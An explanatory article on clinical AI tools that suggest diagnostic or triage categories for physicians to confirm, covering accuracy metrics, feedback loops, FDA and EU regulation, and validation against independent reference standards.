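# Clinical AI that suggests classifications for physicians to confirm: validation, learning from feedback and safety

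## How a tool suggests a classification and a physician settles it

Clinical classification software assigns a patient to a category that doctors already use, such as a diagnosis, a grade of severity, a level of urgency or a route through the hospital. The software covered here only proposes the category. A physician, or in some settings a nurse, accepts or replaces it, and the result goes into the patient's record. Most recent tools use machine learning, meaning that their makers fitted a statistical model to the records of earlier patients instead of writing the rules by hand. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) counts 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, including devices that do not suggest categories.

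### One patient, from arrival to record

In an invented example, an emergency department sees 1,000 patients with breathlessness, and 100 of them have a certain condition, say a blood clot in the lung. One of the 1,000 is a 62-year-old man. The tool takes from his record his age, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the complaint that the nurse typed in. The model turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and his is 0.34.

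Someone has to set a threshold, here 0.20, to turn the score into a category. The tool then suggests that the condition is present in every patient at or above the threshold and absent in everyone below it. This patient's score meets the threshold, so the tool suggests a clot in his lung. The physician knows things that the model does not, because she has listened to his chest, looked at his legs and asked about recent journeys and operations. She may accept the suggestion or revise it, and what she enters decides whether he is treated, has more tests or goes home.

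Tools often compute several scores at once. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied one that three emergency departments in a single US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023 to help nurses sort new arrivals into five levels of urgency, with level 1 the most urgent. The model uses age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will have emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with a plain-language explanation, and may assign that level or a different one.

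### What such tools classify

Patients at triage levels 1 and 2 go to the front of the queue, while hospitals commonly send those at levels 4 and 5 to fast-track areas for quick treatment. In the departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% before the tool to 35.4% after it. This change does not show that the new levels were more accurate, and some of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use a similar system, which recommends a category from Level I to Level IV, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey of nurses there.

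Reading medical images is another large use of these tools. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists in the German breast-screening programme. For each examination, they could choose whether to use a tool from the Berlin company Vara, which employs some of the researchers. The tool tags the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist and has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist reads the images first, and if she calls them unsuspicious but the model gave them a very high score, an alert marks the suspect region and prompts her to accept or reject the suggestion. Unlike the physician in the invented emergency department, she has already given her own answer when she sees this alert.

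In pathology the category is often a subtype or a grade, which a specialist reads from a slide of tissue. The model in *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* sorts ovarian carcinomas into histotypes, the subtypes that pathologists distinguish under the microscope. Its developers concluded that it needs further external validation before clinical use. The tool in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests a grade group, which pathologists use to rank prostate cancers. When it disagreed with specialists, its grade was often adjacent or nearly adjacent to theirs, but it also graded some tumours too high and mistook artefacts on the slide for disease. The researchers held that the final grade must remain with the reporting pathologist. When there are several ordered categories, a count of right and wrong suggestions leaves out the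 size of each error, which matters because errors of one grade and three grades may lead to very different treatment.

A classification can also determine what happens to the patient next. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes an urgent skin-cancer service at two hospital sites, where software sorted images of skin lesions into benign cases, for discharge, and high-risk cases, for assessment by a dermatologist working remotely. With such a tool, a wrong category immediately leads to the wrong next step. The software in this service did more than suggest a classification, because it discharged the benign cases itself.

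### Tools that only display and tools that act

The usual umbrella term, clinical decision support, is a loose one. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes, people use it for alerts and reminders, guidelines, standard sets of orders, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and reference information as well as for help with diagnosis. A guideline that opens on the screen, or a chart of the last ten blood tests, leaves all the classifying to the physician. In pathology, the FDA's *Product Classification*, a catalogue of device types, has an entry for software that evaluates scanned slides and informs the user about areas of clinical interest, to assist in reaching a diagnosis. The FDA has a separate entry for software with which pathologists view and manipulate the same slides, and AI image analysis falls outside it. (Whether a given tool counts as a regulated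 medical device is a question with its own rules.)

In radiology, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* describes software that characterises a lesion while the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and care.

Other tools produce results that take effect without anyone's confirmation. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or rescreening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the image (*FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, Retinal Physician). In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast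 AI*). At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms.

Much the same output can be a suggestion or a final decision depending on the workflow around it, so *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades autonomy by the task and the action in their setting. In the German study, a "normal" tag was a suggestion. Radiologists still read the tagged examinations, and in the group with AI support they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them. Screening would have missed those 20 if the tag had been final. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled that arrangement, with a respectable result for automation. The modelled cancer detection rate was still 16.7% above that of the group without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything.

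### Suggestion, confirmed label and true category

People discussing a tool's "accuracy" in use often conflate three categories that can all differ for the same patient. The suggestion is the category the tool proposes. The confirmed label is the category recorded after the physician accepts or revises the suggestion. The true category is the one the patient actually has. Because no one can observe the true category directly, researchers use a reference standard, the best available evidence of it, which they establish without seeing the suggestion.

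In the German study, the safety-net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them (about 48%). Of the accepted alerts, 541 ended in a recall for further tests and 204, fewer than one in five, in a diagnosis of cancer. A low share is expected, since a screening alert is meant only to prompt a closer look, but it does mean that a physician's acceptance is poor evidence that the suggestion was right. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists did not accept are harder to judge, because unless another reader raised a suspicion, the woman had no further tests, and any cancer that the alert had correctly marked would be found only later.

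Labels in the record are unreliable even when no tool has suggested them. In *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) cite an investigation of pulmonary embolism, the lung clot in the example above, in which up to 18% of patients with the diagnosis code were false positives, and one of sickle cell disease in which the codes for certain genotypes were only 23% accurate. For their own classifiers, they asked three clinicians to agree on a label for each patient in a small sample, because checking tens of thousands of records by hand would have cost too much.

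A label that seems correct at screening can also turn out to be wrong later. A review of mammography AI, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found a cancer prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers detected at screening, and of 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also counted cancers found between screenings over 12 or 24 months of follow-up. The studies drew on different populations, so follow-up may not explain the whole difference. Still, some women labeled "clear" at screening will already have had cancer.

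In triage, there may be no later test that settles the classification. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compared a triage system built on a language model with expert consensus and with severity as defined by the patient's outcome. These two standards can disagree. For example, a patient whom every expert would have called urgent may do well because the staff treated him immediately.

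### Measuring the suggestions

In the example of the 1,000 invented patients, a reference standard is available for everyone. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who are correctly identified, and specificity is the share of patients without it who are correctly cleared. The tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The physicians, working without it, have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

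| Illustration: 1,000 patients, 100 with the condition | Tool alone | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present, identified | 90 | 80 |
| Condition present, missed | 10 | 20 |
| Condition absent, cleared | 810 | 855 |
| Condition absent, wrongly flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Right answers | 900 | 935 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 65 |

The number of correct answers alone is misleading. A program that declared all 1,000 patients free of the condition would also be right 900 times, but it would be useless, because it would miss all 100 patients who have it. The tool finds 90 of those 100, ten more than the physicians do, but it also raises twice as many false alarms.

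Predictive values are calculated from the same counts. Positive predictive value is the share of positive suggestions that are right, here 90 out of 180, or 50%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative suggestions that are right, here 810 out of 820, or nearly 99%. Both depend on how common the condition is. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would be about 8%. Positive predictive values of this order are normal in screening programmes. In the German study, where doctors detected cancer in about 6 women per 1,000, the positive predictive value of a recall was 17.9% with AI support and 14.9% without.

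Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold. If the department raised it from 0.20 to 0.40, the tool would no longer flag the man with a score of 0.34. It would also stop flagging many patients without a clot and some with one, so there would be fewer false alarms and more missed clots. The best threshold can't be calculated from the scores alone, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to scan a healthy person.

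A threshold chosen on old data may also not suit new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. When the system was then run at 12 working sites, without affecting care, the distribution of the data had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

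Calibration is a property of the scores, not the categories. A tool is well calibrated if, among all patients with a score of 0.34, about 34 in every 100 have the condition. In the example, good calibration would mean an average score of 0.50 among the 180 flagged patients, since half of them are ill. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every score is twice what it should be. Poor calibration matters more to a physician who sees the score than to one who sees only the category. But a physician who sees only the category can't tell how likely the condition is. The man of 62 appears on her screen as a suggested case, although his score implies odds of about two to one that he does not have the condition.

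### Two questions of safety

The tool and the physicians make different numbers of errors, and in different directions, which is the reason for combining them. Physicians working alone would give 65 patients a wrong label. If they accepted every suggestion from the tool, 100 patients would get a wrong label, a worse result than without it. If they corrected every wrong suggestion and kept every right one, no patients would be mislabeled. Real departments fall somewhere between these extremes, depending partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The safety of the combination therefore depends on whether the physician's check catches the tool's errors.

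The confirmed labels are also an obvious source of new training data, because they accumulate with every patient and a physician has signed off on each one. But she had already seen the tool's suggestion when she did. If the tool learned from her answers, its own past output would help shape the data its maker uses to retrain and test it, which is called a feedback loop. It is unclear whether the maker can treat a physician's answer as the truth when the tool has influenced it.

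## When such a tool is a regulated medical device

In the United States, a physician's ability to check a tool's recommendations can determine whether a regulator reviews the tool before doctors use it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. This exclusion, now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies only if a health care professional can examine the basis for a recommendation and reach their own judgement.

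The FDA explains how it interprets the section in its guidance on clinical decision support, issued on 29 January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists the earlier versions as drafts from 2017 and 2019, a first final text from 2022 and a revision from 6 January 2026, which the January 29 version corrected. Guidance does not bind makers, who may take another approach if it satisfies the statute, but it is the best indication of which products the agency will pursue.

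### Four criteria

Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria, each of which concerns what the maker intends it to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
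3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The FDA judges each function of a product separately, so one program can have regulated and unregulated parts. The agency counts nurses, pharmacists and other licensed staff as health care professionals, but software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device.

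### Images, signals and medical information

Any tool that analyses a medical image fails criterion 1, even if a physician carefully checks its output. The FDA counts scans, x-rays, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, as well as pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. Software that reads mammograms, grades prostate slides or sorts skin lesions is therefore a device. Software that takes a finding, such as a suspicious breast lesion, from a radiologist's written report can fall outside the device definition, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image.

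Measurements are harder to sort, because the same vital sign can be a single fact or one point in a series. A blood pressure reading from one clinic visit is medical information. Repeated or sequential measurements form what the FDA calls a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples are not sorted strictly by how often measurements are taken. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and lists several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software cannot be exempt if it estimates the size of a heart attack over 24 hours from repeated readings of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or if it searches hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is deteriorating.

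Criterion 2 also requires that the relevance of each input to the patient's care rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the maker adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, the FDA will regulate the tool. This is awkward for machine learning, which is attractive partly because it can find predictors that no textbook lists.

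### One suggestion or several

Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts software that gives the professional a list of options, a ranked list or a list of possible next steps, but not software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A classification tool normally proposes one category for each patient, so on this reading it fails the criterion.

In the guidance, however, the FDA says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means that it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. The software is still legally a device, and its maker is relying on a policy that the agency can revise, not on an exemption in the statute.

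The condition fits a classifier awkwardly, because the tool itself estimates whether a single category is appropriate for the patient, and whenever it is wrong, another category was the appropriate one. The FDA is more exact about diagnostic software, and allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", which is a demanding standard. In the invented emergency department, only half of the tool's positive suggestions are right, so its maker could hardly claim enforcement discretion for them. Nearly all of the negative suggestions are right, so the maker would have a better case for those if the tool met the other criteria.

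### Time, and what the physician must see

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm that warns of stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record. For the same reason, the FDA would regulate a tool that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours, but not one that predicts them at some time in the future.

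When there is time to review a suggestion, the maker has to give the physician enough information to do so. For a tool like the one that assessed the man of 62, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its purpose, intended patients and intended users. It should also list the inputs, explain why they matter and how to obtain them, and specify the data quality required. A plain-language account should cover the general method, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance was untested or variable. The screen should show the facts about this man that bear on the suggestion, and warn the physician if, say, his oxygen reading is missing or implausible. The FDA also wants the most important information first, because too much detail would make the suggestion harder to review.

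These demands apply whether or not the software is proprietary, and a maker's disclosure can fall short in several ways at once. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that uses the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published summary results. The FDA still calls it a device, because the physician cannot tell which inputs the tool used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most for her patient. For a complex model, it may be hard to show which variables mattered most, since the maker can list every input and still be unable to explain simply how they combined.

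### Four tools and their close relatives

The FDA pairs tools it would not regulate with similar ones it would, and Faruq and Deoras name the criterion at issue in each case.

| Software | Criterion it fails | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, from their history and documented findings | 3, because it recommends one pathway | Enforcement discretion |
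| Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after trauma | 4, because care may be urgent | Regulated device |
| Offers a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain a patient's illness) from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | 3, when it gives a single diagnosis | Enforcement discretion |
| Establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images, waveforms or other signals | 1, and it also directs the professional's judgement | Regulated device |

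The two back-pain tools produce the same kind of output and differ only in urgency. Urgency seems a sensible place to draw the line, because a physician in a hurry can check less. The case for separating the two diagnostic tools is weaker, because a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia harms the patient equally whether the software used blood results or a chest x-ray. The FDA explains that Congress kept image and signal software within the definition of a device, and that the agency has regulated such products for many years.

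The hypothetical tool for breathless patients would be a regulated device. It uses single readings taken on arrival, so it may well meet criteria 1 and 2, but it names one diagnosis, and a possible clot in the lung is an emergency. Changing the output to a ranked list of causes would resolve the problem with criterion 3, but physicians would still lack time for review.

### How much the professional's review can bear

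The FDA does not enforce its rules against the back-pain tool, partly because a professional will review its recommendation and act on it. There is little evidence that such a review catches errors. The FDA states in its guidance that automation bias grows in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information, citing only a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings for a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Even if urgency does increase the bias, it does not follow that physicians with more time find the mistakes, and those are the physicians the FDA relies on when it chooses not to enforce. Researchers have since run experiments on automation bias with clinicians, but the agency cites none of them.

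A maker whose software meets the four criteria does not have to find out how close its users come to accepting every suggestion. In the illustration, physicians who accepted every suggestion would do worse than physicians without the tool.

The guidance partly addresses this concern. The disclosures are meant to enable the physician to disagree with the software, and the FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to show that the disclosures work. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, and it keeps urgent uses under regulation. The statute limits what more the FDA could require, because the exemption depends on whether the maker *intends* the professional to rely primarily on the software. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a type of exempt software back under regulation by an order, after notice and public comment, on finding that it would be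 reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

All of this gives physicians the opportunity to review a suggestion. A usability test would show whether they use it only if the test included wrong suggestions and counted how many the users corrected. In the German screening programme, radiologists declined more than half of the safety-net alerts, which is some evidence that professionals do not simply defer. But they had read the images themselves before any alert appeared, and the FDA does not ask makers of exempt software to arrange the work in that order.

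### Routes to market for devices

If the software is a device, the maker next has to establish the device's class, which is I for low risk, II for moderate risk and III for high risk. The class largely determines which of three routes the maker takes and how much evidence it needs.

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For classification software, these data usually come from tests on stored cases with a reference standard, and trials that follow patients are uncommon. Some makers also run a reader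 study, in which clinicians classify cases with and without the tool.

The De Novo route is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, came to market this way in 2018. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a regulation for the new type of device, often with "special controls" that set the evidence that later products must provide. Those products can then use the first one as their predicate. For example, the special controls for radiology software that characterises lesions suspicious for cancer require the maker to show that readers perform better with the device than without it, on suitable measures of diagnostic accuracy. Exempt decision support has no such requirement.

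Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

If the invented tool were real, its maker would look for a predicate that estimates a similar risk from similar data. If there was none, the maker would probably submit a De Novo request. The tool's 90% sensitivity and specificity would be the main evidence in the submission, but they would not show what happens when physicians see the suggestions. Clearance under 510(k) would mean only that the tool was comparable to its predicate. By Lunde's count, makers had tested only three of the cleared AI devices on patient outcomes.

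A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and does not then require a new submission for each authorised change, according to *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*, an overview by the law firm Maynard Nexsen.

### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

The FDA has no final guidance on what an AI device submission as a whole should contain. On 7 January 2025 it published a draft that covers AI-enabled devices from design to use, including transparency, bias and monitoring after sale, and makes recommendations for marketing submissions. Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that makers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population, MedTech Dive reported.

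For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its "B-list", the documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had moved it to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Until it is published, makers have a fairly detailed draft of what reviewers would like to see, which the agency may still change.

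The same list of priorities includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Generative models produce new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs, and developers have begun to build triage and diagnostic tools on them. These models are hard to test by the usual methods. *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, by Digital Health Insights (2026), explains that the same prompt can produce different results and that a maker cannot try every input a user might type.

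In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. According to the page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers to carry out the ideas it discusses.

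### Two axes of risk

The paper's framework places each function of a generative device on two axes (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving information without direction, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output, which range from limited to severe. Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, compares this to the established practice in device risk management of weighing the probability of harm against its severity.

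Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of risk levels. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison-ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a maker could not lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor".

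Under this scheme, a tool that displayed the score of 0.34 for the 62-year-old man might count as giving information. If it displayed an instruction for the physician to treat him for a clot, it would be directing an action, and if it ordered the scan itself under her supervision, it would be taking an action. The consequences of an error would be severe in all three cases.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the statutory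 definition of a device.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The paper bases its approach to evidence before sale on how doctors qualify. The first step would be an examination, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists its ten elements, which include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, clinical knowledge, consistency over repeated runs, performance in different groups of patients, and communication, which covers automation bias. The maker would have to test the finished product, configured as it will be for users, and could not rely on the underlying model's scores.

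In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the maker would do one or more of the following: run the device on records of past patients; run it on current patients with the output hidden from those who treat them (a silent run); test it with actors playing patients; have clinicians judge its answers in real cases; or carry out a prospective study. Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study.

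To judge whether a device is good enough, the FDA paper quoted by Digital Health Insights suggests comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", and asking whether it does as well or better. There may be no plain answer for the tool in the example, which finds more clots than the physicians but also raises more false alarms. The FDA also raises the possibility of testing the clinician and the device together as a team, which is the more relevant comparison for a tool that only suggests classifications.

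The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions for device makers and has supported this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. This is a fair point about the limits of premarket studies, but it is less persuasive for tools whose errors are found only if a physician notices them, because monitoring then depends on the physician's check, whose reliability is in question. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

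There is little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to Innolitics, however, in December 2025 the FDA had cleared a product from UpDoc that includes a language model. Innolitics says the model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content, which may explain why the two sources disagree.

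### The European Union

Under the European Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients. European law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a professional can review. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the software's class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, the product must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

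The back-pain tool that the FDA would not regulate is therefore in class IIa at least, and arguably in IIb, since a wrong referral to a surgeon could lead to an operation. Read literally, Rule 11 puts the hypothetical emergency tool in class III, because a missed clot can kill. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of representatives of national authorities, the class also depends on how much the output contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses in a critical situation is in class III, while software that only guides the next steps is in IIb.

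The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body, so most tools that suggest a diagnosis will qualify. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

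In the United States, under the FDA's criterion 4, a physician's ability to review the basis of a suggestion can take the software out of regulation. In Europe, Article 14 requires the maker to build that ability into software that remains regulated. Neither provision sets a minimum for how many errors the physician should catch.

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 delayed it by a year. The amendments aim to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions, according to *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release on approving them in June. Until Article 14 applies, the Medical Device Regulation governs these tools, with its own requirements for risk management and clinical evidence.

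The regulation may change before that date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove requirements duplicated between the AI Act and the device regulation, and to have the Commission write rules tailored to medical AI. They also want hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The committee would let makers support their safety claims with a wider range of clinical data, including published studies that have not yet passed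 peer review. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so a maker planning for August 2028 does not yet know whether its duty of human oversight will come from Article 14 or from separate device rules.

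## Testing the suggestions against an independent standard

A maker that submits a tool to a regulator has to show how often the tool's suggestions match a reference standard without a physician correcting them. The calculation is easy, and most mistakes in these studies come from how patients are chosen and where the categories treated as true come from.

### Fixing the use and the version

The maker first writes down the tool's intended use, meaning which patients it is for, when in their care it is used, and which category it suggests. The invented tool is for breathless patients on arrival, and it suggests whether they have a clot in the lung. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA recommends that studies of yes-or-no tests draw their patients from the intended population, covering the whole range of disease and the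 other illnesses that complicate the diagnosis. A study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones leaves out the hard cases and makes the test look more accurate than it is, an error called spectrum bias. If the maker tested the clot tool on healthy volunteers, it would get few false alarms, but the FDA would not want that result reported as specificity. The agency uses that term only for results in people from the intended population who do not have the condition.

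The maker also has to keep the version and the threshold of 0.20 fixed, since a change to either produces a different test. The version should be a locked model, one that gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software already on the market for eye images, found that only 35 of 131 studies reported the model version. A hospital that reads one of the other 96 cannot tell whether the results apply to the product it would be buying.

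### A standard the tool has not influenced

A reference standard has to be independent of the AI's suggestion, but it may combine several kinds of evidence. Under the FDA's definition, the standard then includes the rule for combining them.

A biopsy or a definitive scan usually comes closest to the true category. But doctors order these mainly for patients they already suspect have the disease, so a study that counts only those patients leaves out people whom both the doctors and the tool missed. Follow-up can cover everyone, but it takes time, and treatment may prevent the event that would have revealed the disease. A reasonable standard for the clot tool would combine a scan of the lung's arteries for patients under suspicion with some months of follow-up for the rest. Even an outcome that looks objective can depend on someone's judgment. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent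 trial*, tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. They defined obstruction by whether the child eventually had surgery, a decision on which surgeons differ.

Where there is no such evidence, a panel of experts can set criteria and classify each patient from the record. The FDA wants the panel to do this independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental x-ray tools, rated a study's reference standard at high risk of bias on that basis alone if annotators had seen the model's output.

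The confirmed label fails this requirement because the physician saw the suggestion before recording the label. If the physicians in the illustration accepted every suggestion, the record would match the tool in all 1,000 cases, and the tool's 100 errors would not be counted. Real physicians don't accept every suggestion, but any influence the suggestions have will tend to raise the measured accuracy.

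There is some evidence of how strongly AI suggestions can influence physicians. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight pathologists classified the same cases with and without AI assistance. With assistance, agreement among the pathologists, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Accuracy also rose, from 83.2% to 91.7%, so much of the convergence was on the right answer. But any pathologists the tool misled would have converged on the same wrong answer, and the assisted labels alone do not show which cases these were.

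### Re-reading only the disagreements

Some labels in any record are wrong. Discrepant resolution means comparing the tool with the existing labels and calling in an expert only where the two differ. This saves scarce expert time, but the FDA describes the practice as "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of imperfect labels.

In the agency's worked example of 220 patients, a new test agrees with an older, imperfect one in 211, or 95.9%. Researchers then check the nine disagreements against a reference standard and find that the new test was right in eight. If they correct the older test's results accordingly, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. In doing so, they assume that both tests were right in all 211 agreements, but in the example both missed the same six patients with the condition and flagged the same healthy patient.

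| The FDA's example, 220 patients | After settling only the nine disagreements | Reference standard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted as having the condition | 46 | 51 |
| Of these, found by the new test | 45 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99.4% |

Re-examining only the cases where the test and the reference disagree inflates their apparent agreement, because a second look can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that settling these cases by coin toss instead of by an expert would also raise the apparent agreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that the bias usually favours the test.

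The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. Suppose that experts in the same example examined all nine disagreements, all 40 patients whom both tests called positive, and a random third (57) of the 171 whom both called negative. If they found two missed patients among the 57, they would estimate six among the 171. The estimated sensitivity would then be 44 out of 51, which matches the true value. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* works out the precision of such designs and finds that they can save a great deal of testing. But sampling makes the estimate less certain. If the 57 had included one missed patient, the estimated sensitivity would have been 92%, and with three it would have been 81%.

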